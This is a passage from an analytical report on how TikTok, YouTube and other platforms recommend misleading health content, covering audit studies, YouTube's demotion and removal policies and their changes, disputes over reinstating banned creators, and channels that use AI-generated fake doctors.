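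This result differs from the mental-health audit, where mental-health videos filled the feed within days. The reason may be that those accounts lingered only on that subject, while the vaccine accounts also engaged with cooking videos. A user interested only in vaccines might have received more vaccine videos.

Competition from cooking can't be the whole explanation, because the politics accounts also accepted cooking videos, and politics still made up 60% to 80% of their feeds. TikTok may hold back vaccine videos, or it may have had fewer to recommend. The researchers doubt the second explanation because the leading vaccine and politics hashtags were used about equally often, around 20 to 30 million times. But hashtag counts don't show how many anti-vaccine videos remained on the site.

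A smaller test is consistent with TikTok restricting such videos. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) cites a study in which five TikTok accounts posing as 13-year-old girls viewed 600 videos and saw no misinformation about COVID-19 or weight loss. If the videos were independent draws, finding none in 600 would still be compatible with a true misinformation share of up to 0.5%.

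The vaccine result does not apply to YouTube in 2021, when the accounts in the audit by Tomlein and colleagues received many vaccine videos on their home feeds. YouTube has changed since, and nobody appears to have repeated that test recently.

### Searching for trouble

In an August 2026 audit, Saffari and Pierri compared the videos TikTok recommends in its feed with those it returns in search. Their accounts posed as people aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden, three for each combination of age and country, and collected 36,971 videos. Some accounts only scrolled, around New Year 2026. In April 2026, the accounts scrolled, searched for words linked to harm, and scrolled again. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled a sample of about a seventh of the videos.

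Between 35% and 56% of the search results were harmful. In ten of the twelve combinations, the harmful share was 1.5 to 7.5 times that of the feed just before the search. The largest jump was for French accounts aged 19, from 6.7% to 50.4%. The two exceptions were Italian accounts aged 13 and 16, whose feeds were already 44% and 34% harmful. When the accounts went back to scrolling, the rates returned to within a few points of their earlier levels.

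Three of the 13 kinds of harm clearly concern health:

- disordered eating and body image, for which the accounts searched terms such as "restrictive diets" and "lose weight"
- alcohol, tobacco and drugs, for which they searched those words
- suicide and self-harm, for which they did not search

Together these made up 341 of the 1,591 videos flagged by at least one of two versions of the labelling. Sexually suggestive videos were a larger group, with 623. The "integrity and authenticity" category included misinformation that could cause serious harm, fake engagement and deceptive editing. The accounts did not search for this category, and only 39 flagged videos fell into it. These counts are approximate, because the model and the human labellers chose the same main category for only 15 of the 52 videos that both called harmful.

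Saffari and Pierri say the jump is not amplification by the recommender, since a search for harmful material should return more of it. The quick return to normal is also weaker evidence than it looks, because their script moved on after half a second to a second and gave TikTok almost no viewing time to learn from. A teenager who watched the diet videos to the end might find more of them in the feed the next day.

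Jamie and colleagues looked directly at misleading health claims in their July 2026 audit of breast-cancer searches on TikTok, which did not cover the feed. All 30 accounts had the same profile, a 45-year-old woman, and only the wording of the searches varied. A language model wrote 84 queries, using post titles from a Reddit breast-cancer forum as examples. Some were clinical ("core needle biopsy breast"), some sought other patients' stories, and some sought alternatives to standard care. Half were written as if by someone who had noticed a symptom, and half as if by someone in treatment.

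For symptoms, the alternative wording returned 8.6 times the share of misinformation that the clinical wording did, and for treatment 7.6 times. The statistical model in the study gives an odds ratio of 17.6 for the first comparison. Both figures describe the same gap, because odds ratios are larger than ratios of shares when the outcome is common:

(0.541 / 0.459) / (0.063 / 0.937) ≈ 17.6

The researchers included some alternative queries that named no remedy, such as "avoid biopsy breast lump", so that the gap would not depend only on words like "herbal". Searches for patients' stories also used everyday language but returned the least misinformation, so informal wording alone does not explain the difference.

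For alternative searches about symptoms, misleading videos made up 63.8% of the first five results and 48.9% of results 11 to 25, so demoting a few top results would not help much. Even a clinically worded search, "evidence-based breast cancer recovery", returned misinformation in 15 of 55 relevant results.

The study had no baseline for what TikTok's search could have returned. If most videos that match "holistic breast cancer recovery" are misleading, a search engine that only matched words would produce the same gap. The queries also don't represent people who have no view yet and type something vague, the group the researchers consider most important for policy.

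Wording probably has a similar effect on YouTube, since the "microchip" searches in the Swiss audit suggested the same pattern. The percentages do not apply to YouTube, because the two sites hold different videos and rank them differently.

### What is known about YouTube Shorts

No published audit of YouTube's Shorts feed appears to have measured misleading health videos. Existing audits mostly cover politics, and they give mixed evidence on whether findings about TikTok apply to Shorts.

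Viewing time affects recommendations on both platforms. In *Simulating User Watch-Time to Investigate Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations*, bots received more relevant Shorts when they watched matching ones for longer, but the gain depended on the topic. A language model scored the relevance of each video's title from 0 to 2.

For videos about Russia in general, average relevance over the 50 steps roughly doubled with longer viewing, from 0.16 to 0.32. For the South China Sea dispute, it rose only from 0.10 to 0.12. If health works the same way, watching for longer might bring many more videos about dieting but few more about a particular fake cure. Even the higher scores are low, so most of the feed was about something else. The browsers were not signed in, and an account with a long history might receive more videos on the subject it watches.

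*Investigating Algorithmic Bias in YouTube Shorts* (2025) reports that relevance fell sharply after the first recommendation when the starting video was political, and that longer viewing led to more sustained drift. Both results could be true if the study used longer viewing for all videos, not only those on the topic, because that would give YouTube no information about a particular interest.

Political videos also faded quickly on Shorts but persisted on TikTok. The methods could explain this difference, because the TikTok accounts had signed in, watched 25 videos on their topic beforehand and kept engaging with it. Until someone tests identical accounts on both platforms, neither result is a reliable guide to how the other platform recommends health videos.

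Studies of other harms suggest Shorts is not necessarily safer than TikTok. Eltaher and colleagues cite an experiment with ten accounts in which 61.5% of the videos recommended on Shorts contained anti-feminist, racist or similar material, compared with 34.7% on TikTok. For their own study, they labelled 3,000 videos from TikTok, YouTube and Instagram by hand. When accounts scrolled on YouTube without searching, 15% of the videos shown to those registered as aged 13 were harmful, compared with 8.17% for those registered as 18. The study counted many kinds of harm together, so these two figures don't measure how much false health advice young viewers received.

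A health audit of Shorts could reuse the lingering design from the mental-health study, with some accounts that linger on misleading videos, others that linger on accurate videos about the same subject, and others that never searched. Shorts would be harder to label than long videos because their titles often give little information. *A Keyframe-Based Approach for Auditing Bias in YouTube Shorts Recommendations* (2025) compares still images from the videos instead. This can show when the subject changes, but not what a doctor holding a pill bottle is claiming.

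### Nutrition posts by popular influencers

*Nutrition in the Influencer Era* (Shine and Minehan, 2026) measured how much nutrition misinformation influencers post on Instagram and TikTok. The researchers collected 37,364 nutrition posts that 100 influencers with large followings published between March 2024 and March 2025. They classified 785 of a random sample of 1,000 posts as misinformation. They could verify nutrition qualifications for only 24 of the 100 influencers.

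Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Health Advice from Influencers Is So, So Bad* that more than 80% of the posts were videos. In one post, an influencer promoted apricot seeds as a cancer cure and told followers that "THEY WANT US TO FEAR WHAT HEALS". Apricot seeds don't cure cancer, and they contain enough cyanide to poison people.

The random sample is good evidence about the 37,364 posts it came from. The margin of error is about 2.5 percentage points, so roughly 28,000 to 30,000 of those posts would probably have received the same label. The sample is not evidence about all nutrition posts, because the researchers chose the influencers. The definition of "misleading" may also be broad, since one of the five themes in the misleading posts was "insufficient information".

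The study measured prevalence and did not record any recommendations, so it can't show amplification. If half of the nutrition videos in someone's feed were misleading, that share would be 0.64 times the share among these influencers' posts. The feed would have diluted misinformation, but the viewer would still see a lot of it. If popular YouTube creators post similar material, a recommender that favours popular creators will spread false nutrition advice even without favouring false claims as such.

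### Vaccine products on Amazon

Recommenders can also spread health misinformation in online shops. In *Auditing E-Commerce Platforms for Algorithmically Curated Vaccine Misinformation*, Juneja and Mitra (2021) searched Amazon for books and other products on ten vaccine topics and compared five ways of ordering the results. Amazon's default order, "featured", led to more health misinformation, while sorting by newest arrivals led to products that debunked it.

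That comparison comes closer to measuring amplification than most audits of YouTube, because it tests the platform's own ranking against sorting by date. The default order did worse, but newly published books may have been more accurate than older ones at the time, and sorting by price or sales could give a different result.

Juneja and Mitra also found that shoppers' actions on misleading products, such as clicks, could lead them into what they call echo chambers of health misinformation. This resembles what happened on YouTube's home feed when accounts watched pseudoscience. But putting a book in a basket is more deliberate than watching a clip for 30 seconds, and probably reveals more about what the person wants. Amazon also earns money directly when it sells a misleading book, whereas YouTube earns money from the attention a video attracts. The Amazon audit therefore supports the idea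 that a recommender can respond to interest in false health claims by showing more of them, but it can't be used to estimate how much YouTube does so.

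## YouTube's health rules and whether they reduce exposure

YouTube can limit viewers' exposure to misleading health videos mainly by removing them, recommending them less often, or ranking reliable videos above them. Each measure affects different ways that viewers find videos.

| | Which videos | What changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | Videos that break YouTube's rules | Nobody can watch them on YouTube | Copies on other websites |
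| Demotion | Borderline videos | YouTube recommends them less to people who don't subscribe to the channel | Search results, links from other sites and recommendations to subscribers |
| Promotion | Videos that YouTube rates as authoritative | They appear higher in search results and the up-next list | Misleading videos remain available, lower down |

YouTube can also stop a channel from earning advertising money, but many creators have other sources of income. *Conspiracy Brokers* (Ballard, 2022) found that 53% of the demonetised conspiracy channels it studied linked to other websites where they could earn money.

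### How demotion works

To decide which videos to demote, YouTube first asks evaluators in many countries whether a video is inaccurate or misleading, intolerant, or could cause harm. According to YouTube's *The Four Rs of Responsibility, Part 2* (December 2019), up to nine people rate each video, and medical doctors advise on claims about specific treatments. YouTube combines the ratings into a score for how likely the video is to be borderline.

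YouTube then trains a classifier to predict how the evaluators would rate videos they have not seen. If the classifier marks a video as borderline, the recommender ranks it lower, regardless of the video's predicted engagement.

Evaluators also judge how authoritative a video is. They consider what expertise the subject requires, the reputation of the speaker and the channel, and whether the video delivers what it promises. On news and information topics, YouTube promotes videos with higher scores.

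YouTube says the evaluators follow public guidelines. When YouTube announced the demotions in January 2019, Gizmodo identified these guidelines as Google's instructions for rating search results, a document of more than 160 pages. A spokesperson refused to explain on the record how much of the document applied to YouTube.

YouTube's classifier, like those auditors use, will sometimes be wrong. Because borderline videos are rare, it may demote more ordinary videos than borderline ones. A higher threshold for demotion would spare more ordinary videos but miss more borderline ones.

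YouTube argues that demotion doesn't hurt its business. After it demoted tabloid-style videos, total watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months, compared with when it set no limits. This suggests that sensational videos can attract clicks but still reduce viewing over time, though YouTube has not published a similar result for health videos. It also says that flat-Earth videos get far fewer views on average than other videos, but this is weaker evidence because YouTube had already been demoting them for two years.

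### Testing the 70% claim

In December 2019, YouTube reported a 70% fall in watch time for the videos it was demoting. The figure covers only recommendations to Americans from channels they didn't subscribe to, and it compares 17 September to 14 October 2019 with January 2019, when the demotions began. YouTube made more than 30 changes to its recommendations in between.

Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) checked the claim from outside YouTube in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos*. Chaslot is a former Google engineer and one of YouTube's best-known critics. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, the researchers took the latest video from each of about 1,100 popular news and information channels and recorded the first 20 videos in its up-next list. They kept the 1,000 videos recommended most often each day, which gave them more than 8 million recommendations.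 They used American internet addresses and no cookies, so the results show what YouTube recommended to viewers with no viewing history.

Their classifier estimated the probability that each video promoted a conspiracy theory, using its title, description, tags, transcript and comments. In tests, 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiratorial, and it caught 86% of the conspiratorial ones. The researchers then calculated two shares:

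raw share = Σ pᵢ / N

weighted share = Σ wᵢpᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Here pᵢ is the probability that recommendation *i* is a conspiracy video, counted as zero if it is below 0.5. N is the number of recommendations, and wᵢ is the number of views of the video that recommendation *i* appeared beside. If a video with a million views leads to a conspiracy video and one with a thousand views doesn't, the raw share is about 50% but the weighted share is almost 100%.

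At the end of 2018, just before YouTube's announcement, the raw share peaked at almost 10% and the weighted share at about 6%. Both fell in the spring of 2019, and the raw share briefly dropped to 3% in early June. The weighted share then rebounded, and by February 2020 it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced its measures.

The 40% and 70% figures could both be right because one measures how often YouTube recommends conspiracy videos and the other measures watch time, which also depends on how long people watch per recommendation. If recommendations fell by 40% and watch time by 70%, viewing per recommendation would have halved (0.3 / 0.6 = 0.5). That could happen if YouTube moved the videos further down the list or mainly demoted the most gripping ones. The figures also cover different people and videos, since YouTube's includes people with long watch histories and all borderline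 videos.

Both figures may overstate the policy's effect because they are measured from near a peak, and recommendations of conspiracy videos might have fallen somewhat in 2019 without the policy. YouTube introduced the demotions in the United States first, so a second crawl from another English-speaking country could have shown how much of the fall was due to the policy, but Faddoul and colleagues did not run one.

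### How some channels escaped

The crawl suggests that YouTube judged channels more than individual videos. Ten channels supplied more than 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 and less than 0.5% afterwards. The share from five other channels, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. Even if the total number of conspiracy recommendations had halved, these five would have supplied more than 25 times as many as before.

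Most of the rising channels mixed ordinary videos with conspiratorial ones. If YouTube trusted them because of their reputation, it could also keep trusting a doctor's channel that is usually accurate but promotes a false cure.

Faddoul and colleagues offered three explanations for the rebound. Creators may have learned to avoid the demotions, YouTube may have replaced manual decisions with less accurate automatic ones, or it may have relaxed its criteria because viewers were watching less. The researchers can't distinguish between these explanations with their data.

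Health was one of the subjects YouTube handled better. The crawl by Faddoul and colleagues found few recommendations for miracle cures and none for conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus, although many such videos were on the site. They also credited YouTube with filtering out claims that vaccines cause autism. But their crawl started from news channels. BuzzFeed News reporters who started from searches about vaccines in February 2019 did find anti-vaccination recommendations, so YouTube's recommendations may have been worse for viewers who started from a health video than for those who started from a news report.

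### How much total viewing could have fallen

A 70% fall in borderline viewing from non-subscribed recommendations can still leave much of the total. The overall reduction depends on what share of borderline viewing came from those recommendations before 2019. If the share was half and other viewing stayed the same, total borderline viewing would have fallen by 35%.

YouTube's later statements imply a rough upper limit on the fall in total viewing time. In 2021 it said that most views of borderline videos came from sources other than non-subscribed recommendations. If viewing time followed the same pattern, 0.3*x* must be less than 1 − *x*, so *x* was below about 77%. The total would then have fallen by at most 54%, and by less if people searched for videos that YouTube had stopped recommending.

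In 2021, YouTube also set a goal of keeping recommendation-driven views of borderline videos below 0.5% of all views. People watched a billion hours a day in 2018, and 0.5% of that would be five million hours a day, if people watched borderline videos for as long as other videos.

### What removals show

Removal affects every route to a video, including subscriptions and search. Raskin (2025), the senior Democrat on the House Judiciary Committee, quoted a YouTube public health executive who confirmed that the company removed roughly 200,000 videos during the pandemic, between February and October 2020.

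The number of videos YouTube removes is a poor guide to exposure, because many have hardly any viewers when YouTube finds them. YouTube's *Report March 2026* (2026), submitted under a European code of conduct on disinformation, lists 2,789 videos from EU countries that YouTube removed under its misinformation rules in the second half of 2025. The count covers all subjects, including politics. The last column below is calculated from the limits of each band.

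| Views before removal | Videos removed | Total views |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 367 | 0 |
| 1–10 | 735 | At most 7,350 |
| 11–100 | 565 | At most 56,500 |
| 101–1,000 | 539 | At most 539,000 |
| 1,001–10,000 | 408 | At most 4.1 million |
| More than 10,000 | 175 | At least 1.75 million |

About 60% of the videos had 100 views or fewer, and together these had at most 64,000 views. The 175 most-watched videos together had at least 1.75 million. Low view counts may mean that YouTube caught the videos before they spread. But to measure the effect on exposure, researchers would need to know how many views the videos would otherwise have received and how many views went to similar videos that YouTube missed.

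Removals may also discourage creators from making such videos, but a first violation usually brings only a warning, which expires after 90 days if the creator takes a training course. Repeating the violation within that time brings a strike, and YouTube may close a channel that gets three strikes in 90 days. It can also close a channel at once for severe abuse.

### What promotion shows

YouTube has ranked authoritative sources higher in search results and the up-next list since 2017. For vaccines, it aims to show videos from experts such as public health institutions. The evidence that this works is strongest for search, where accounts that looked up COVID-19 in December 2020 received no pseudoscience.

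The up-next list has been less consistent. In 2019, 77% of the videos that YouTube queued after an anti-vaccine video debunked anti-vaccine claims, but by 2021 only 19% did. YouTube still had its policy of promoting authoritative sources, so an announced rule is weak evidence of what viewers see.

YouTube also places panels with background information beside videos on subjects prone to misinformation, whatever opinion the video expresses. It showed these panels almost 5 billion times in the EU in the second half of 2025, but that figure doesn't measure how many people read them or changed their minds.

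### How the rules changed

YouTube's removal rules grew during the pandemic and have since become narrower in some places and broader in others.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | Ban on COVID-19 vaccine claims that contradict expert consensus |
| September 2021 | Similar ban for all approved vaccines |
| July 2022 | Ban on false claims about the safety of abortion |
| August 2023 | One framework for all medical misinformation, with a new ban on promoting harmful or ineffective cancer treatments |
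| December 2024 to March 2025 | End of separate COVID-19 rules |
| October 2025 | Ban on claims that tobacco or nicotine is not addictive or harmful, and a trial scheme for banned creators |

Sources give different dates for the end of YouTube's COVID-19 rules. Lawyers for Alphabet, YouTube's parent company, told Congress in a letter that YouTube had retired them by December 2024, according to Deseret News (2025). YouTube's published log of policy changes dates the change to March 2025.

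The 2023 framework sorted the rules into three categories: prevention, treatment and denial (claims that a disease doesn't exist). YouTube gave "garlic cures cancer" as an example of a claim it would remove. It has since rewritten the policy again. The table compares a version from late 2024 or 2025 with the version in place in July 2026.

| | Earlier version | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Whose guidance counts | Local health authorities or the World Health Organization (WHO) | Local health authorities |
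| Categories | Prevention, treatment, denial | Prevention, treatment |
| COVID-19 | Bans promoting ivermectin as a treatment and denying that people had died | No separate rules |
| How well vaccines work | Bans claims that vaccines do not reduce transmission or infection | Bans claims that vaccines have no impact on preventing disease |
| Colloidal silver | Listed among harmful substances | Not listed |
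| Nicotine | Not mentioned | Bans claims that it is not addictive |

The new vaccine wording is narrower. A video claiming that the measles vaccine prevents severe illness but does nothing to stop the virus spreading would have broken the old rule but might not break the new one. YouTube says its lists of examples are incomplete, so promoting colloidal silver as a cure may still break the rules. YouTube's log has no entry explaining why it dropped the WHO.

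The policy also has exceptions for personal experiences, discussion of specific medical studies and material in the public interest. The July 2026 version mentions congressional proceedings, campaign speeches and debates over ongoing government actions. A mother may therefore describe what happened after her child's vaccination, but YouTube says it will remove videos or channels that show a pattern of promoting misinformation.

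### When a health authority changes its advice

YouTube's current policy prohibits claims that contradict a local health authority's guidance. If the authority changes its guidance, a banned video can become permitted even if the scientific evidence hasn't changed.

YouTube's policy bans content that contradicts official guidance on prevention, so what it covers can change when the guidance does. In May 2025 the US health secretary announced that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) would no longer recommend COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and healthy pregnant women. A video advising healthy children to skip the vaccine contradicted official advice before that change but not afterwards. Read literally, the policy could even apply to a paediatrician who still recommends the vaccine. YouTube's examples all concern claims against vaccines, so the company is unlikely to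 enforce the rule that way.

In November 2025 the CDC changed its website to say that studies had not ruled out a link between infant vaccines and autism. Eight months later, YouTube's policy still listed the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism as an example of banned content. YouTube warns that its policies may lag behind new guidance and may not cover all of it. YouTube may have chosen to keep the rule, or it may not have updated the policy yet.

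Most YouTube videos are available in many countries, and health authorities disagree. A claim might match official advice in the United States and contradict it in Britain. The WHO served as a common reference for such cases, but the July 2026 policy doesn't specify which country's authority applies.

Demotion relies on evaluators' judgments of whether a video is inaccurate or harmful, so it does not formally depend on official guidance. If evaluators keep following the scientific evidence, YouTube could continue to demote videos that make a vaccine claim, even if it no longer removes them. However, an evaluator who checks a claim against a government website may reach a different conclusion after the website changes.

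Auditors who judge videos by scientific consensus will increasingly classify some videos as misleading even though YouTube's rules allow them. An audit could then find more of these videos even if YouTube has become better at enforcing its rules.

### The dispute over banned creators

In September 2025 Alphabet told the House Judiciary Committee in a letter that it would let creators return whose channels it had closed under COVID-19 and election rules that no longer existed. CBS News' *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation* reports that the letter described this as a commitment to free expression. Alphabet's lawyers also accused Biden administration officials of pressing the company to remove pandemic videos that did not break its rules.

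Raskin replied that none of the 20 Alphabet employees the committee had interviewed reported coercion. One executive did not recall pressure from the Biden administration being behind the 2021 change to the vaccine policy. Raskin also pointed out that YouTube introduced its COVID-19 vaccine rule in October 2020, when Donald Trump was president. He suspected that Alphabet was trying to please Trump, since within days of the letter YouTube agreed to pay $24.5 million to settle a lawsuit Trump had brought.

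Both accounts could be partly true, because officials may have lobbied YouTube persistently without threatening it. Several of the witnesses quoted said only that they could not recall any coercion. The testimony is stronger evidence than the letter on whether threats occurred, because lying to Congress is a crime and the letter was unsworn.

The scheme YouTube launched in October 2025 is more limited than the letter suggested. Creators can apply a year after YouTube closed their channel. If YouTube accepts them, they get a new channel without their old subscribers and can upload old videos that comply with the current rules. In August 2026, a YouTube help page still described the scheme as a gradual pilot. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative content creators doubt YouTube’s free speech turnaround* quotes a commentator whom YouTube turned down without giving a reason.

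The scheme's effect on exposure probably depends on recommendations, because a new channel starts with no subscribers. YouTube can still demote the channel's videos as borderline, and the exemption for subscribers will help little until the channel has regained some. But some COVID-19 videos that YouTube once removed can now return, including ones promoting ivermectin if they comply with the general rules on treatment.

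### Free expression and public health

The free-expression argument is strongest against removing videos. Health authorities make mistakes, as they did about how COVID-19 spread, and a rule that protects their guidance can silence people who are right before the authorities are. YouTube cites a lack of clear consensus as a reason for leaving borderline videos up. Governments of any party can also pressure YouTube over which videos to remove. Tying the rules to local health authorities worsens this problem, because a government that changes official guidance can also change what its critics may say on YouTube.

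Demotion is less severe than removal, since people can still find the video, but outsiders can't see which videos YouTube has demoted or check its reasons. A creator whose video starts getting fewer views may not know whether YouTube demoted it or people lost interest.

The public-health case for removing videos is strongest for claims that can kill, such as advice to replace chemotherapy with juice or to treat cancer with apricot seeds. The evidence on these claims is stable, and a patient who acts on them may lose the chance of effective treatment. Demotion also does little to reduce exposure among the heaviest viewers of misleading videos if they mostly watch through subscriptions, as viewers of fringe political channels do. Only removal would reach those viewers, and some of them may follow the creators to other websites.

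These arguments support different rules for different claims. Removal is easier to defend for a short list of dangerous treatments than for disputed questions about who needs a vaccine. YouTube's current policy partly follows this division by naming specific substances and cancer treatments, but it relies on local guidance for the questions that governments are most likely to dispute.

### AI-generated doctors

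Cheap AI video has made it easier to fake the expertise that viewers and YouTube use to judge health advice. Creators without a medical degree can now show a convincing doctor on screen without hiring an actor.

South Korea's health promotion agency reviewed the 100 most-viewed videos on older people's health posted in April 2026. Kim (2026), in *할머니, 건강 유튜브 봐요?* ("Grandma, do you watch health videos on YouTube?"), reports that 42 used AI and 24 impersonated doctors or other experts. Only six featured real experts. Some creators named their channels after invented experts or showed them treating patients in staged scenes.

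After a member of parliament raised the findings, Google Korea reviewed 100 videos from 51 channels. It closed ten channels, which removed 31 videos. It added missing AI labels to 13 videos and stopped advertising income for ten videos on five channels. Google Korea acted months after the videos had attracted viewers, so it probably prevented only a small share of their views.

The 42% figure measures the use of AI rather than false claims, and a hospital could use AI to illustrate accurate advice. The 24 impersonations are more worrying because they mislead viewers about who is speaking, even if the advice is sound. YouTube requires creators to label realistic synthetic videos, but a viewer who sees the label may still assume that a real doctor wrote the script.

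After a notice from Brazil's federal attorney general's office, Google removed 46 YouTube channels that used AI to create fake doctors (Monteiro de Barros, 2026, *Google remove 46 canais do YouTube que usavam IA*). The videos promised cures and promoted treatments without scientific support.

On 25 November 2026, a São Paulo judge reportedly ordered Google to pay 2 million reais (about $350,000) in collective damages and close 14 channels. This comes from an automated report on the Greek technology site iGuRu, which links to an article in *Latin American Post*. According to the report, the judge found that the channels, which sold "treatments" to older people, were part of an organised fraud. In one video an invented doctor promised a cure for diabetes, and in another an 85-year-old man replaced the stomach medicine omeprazole with sweet potato.

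None of these cases shows that YouTube recommended the videos. The Korean review recorded the videos' view counts but not how viewers found them. Many of the views probably came from recommendations, but the videos could also have spread through messaging groups or advertising.

An audit could test this by having accounts watch accurate videos on older people's health and recording how often AI-generated doctors appear in the up-next list and the home feed. Auditors would have to check both the doctors' claims and whether the doctors exist. The test would also show whether YouTube's authority ratings, which take the speaker's reputation into account, distinguish real doctors from invented ones.

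### What European law adds

The European Union's Digital Services Act gives outsiders more ways to examine YouTube. It requires the largest platforms to assess each year the risks their services create, including risks to public health and risks from their recommender systems. They must also pay independent auditors to check each year whether they comply. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request unpublished platform data through national regulators.

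The Act does not make false health claims illegal, but it requires platforms to reduce the serious risks they identify. Alphabet argued in its letter to Congress that the law could force it to remove lawful content, according to PPC Land. The data-access rules are easier to defend on free-expression grounds because they let researchers study recommendations without requiring YouTube to remove anything.

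The published figures have so far been of limited use for questions about health. In its March 2026 report under the European code, YouTube counted removals and information panels for all subjects together. These counts don't show how many people saw a misleading health video or whether YouTube had recommended it. YouTube reported no new measures during the period to limit the spread of disinformation or explain its recommendations to users.

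Outside researchers could produce better evidence with data on how often YouTube showed each health video in the home feed, the up-next list, search and Shorts, and how long people watched. They could then compare misleading videos with accurate ones.

They could also ask for the classifier's scores. If YouTube demotes every video whose score passes a fixed threshold, videos just above and just below it should be very similar. The difference in how often YouTube recommended them afterwards would measure the effect of demotion. Comparing that with the difference in their total views would show how much of the lost audience found the videos in other ways.
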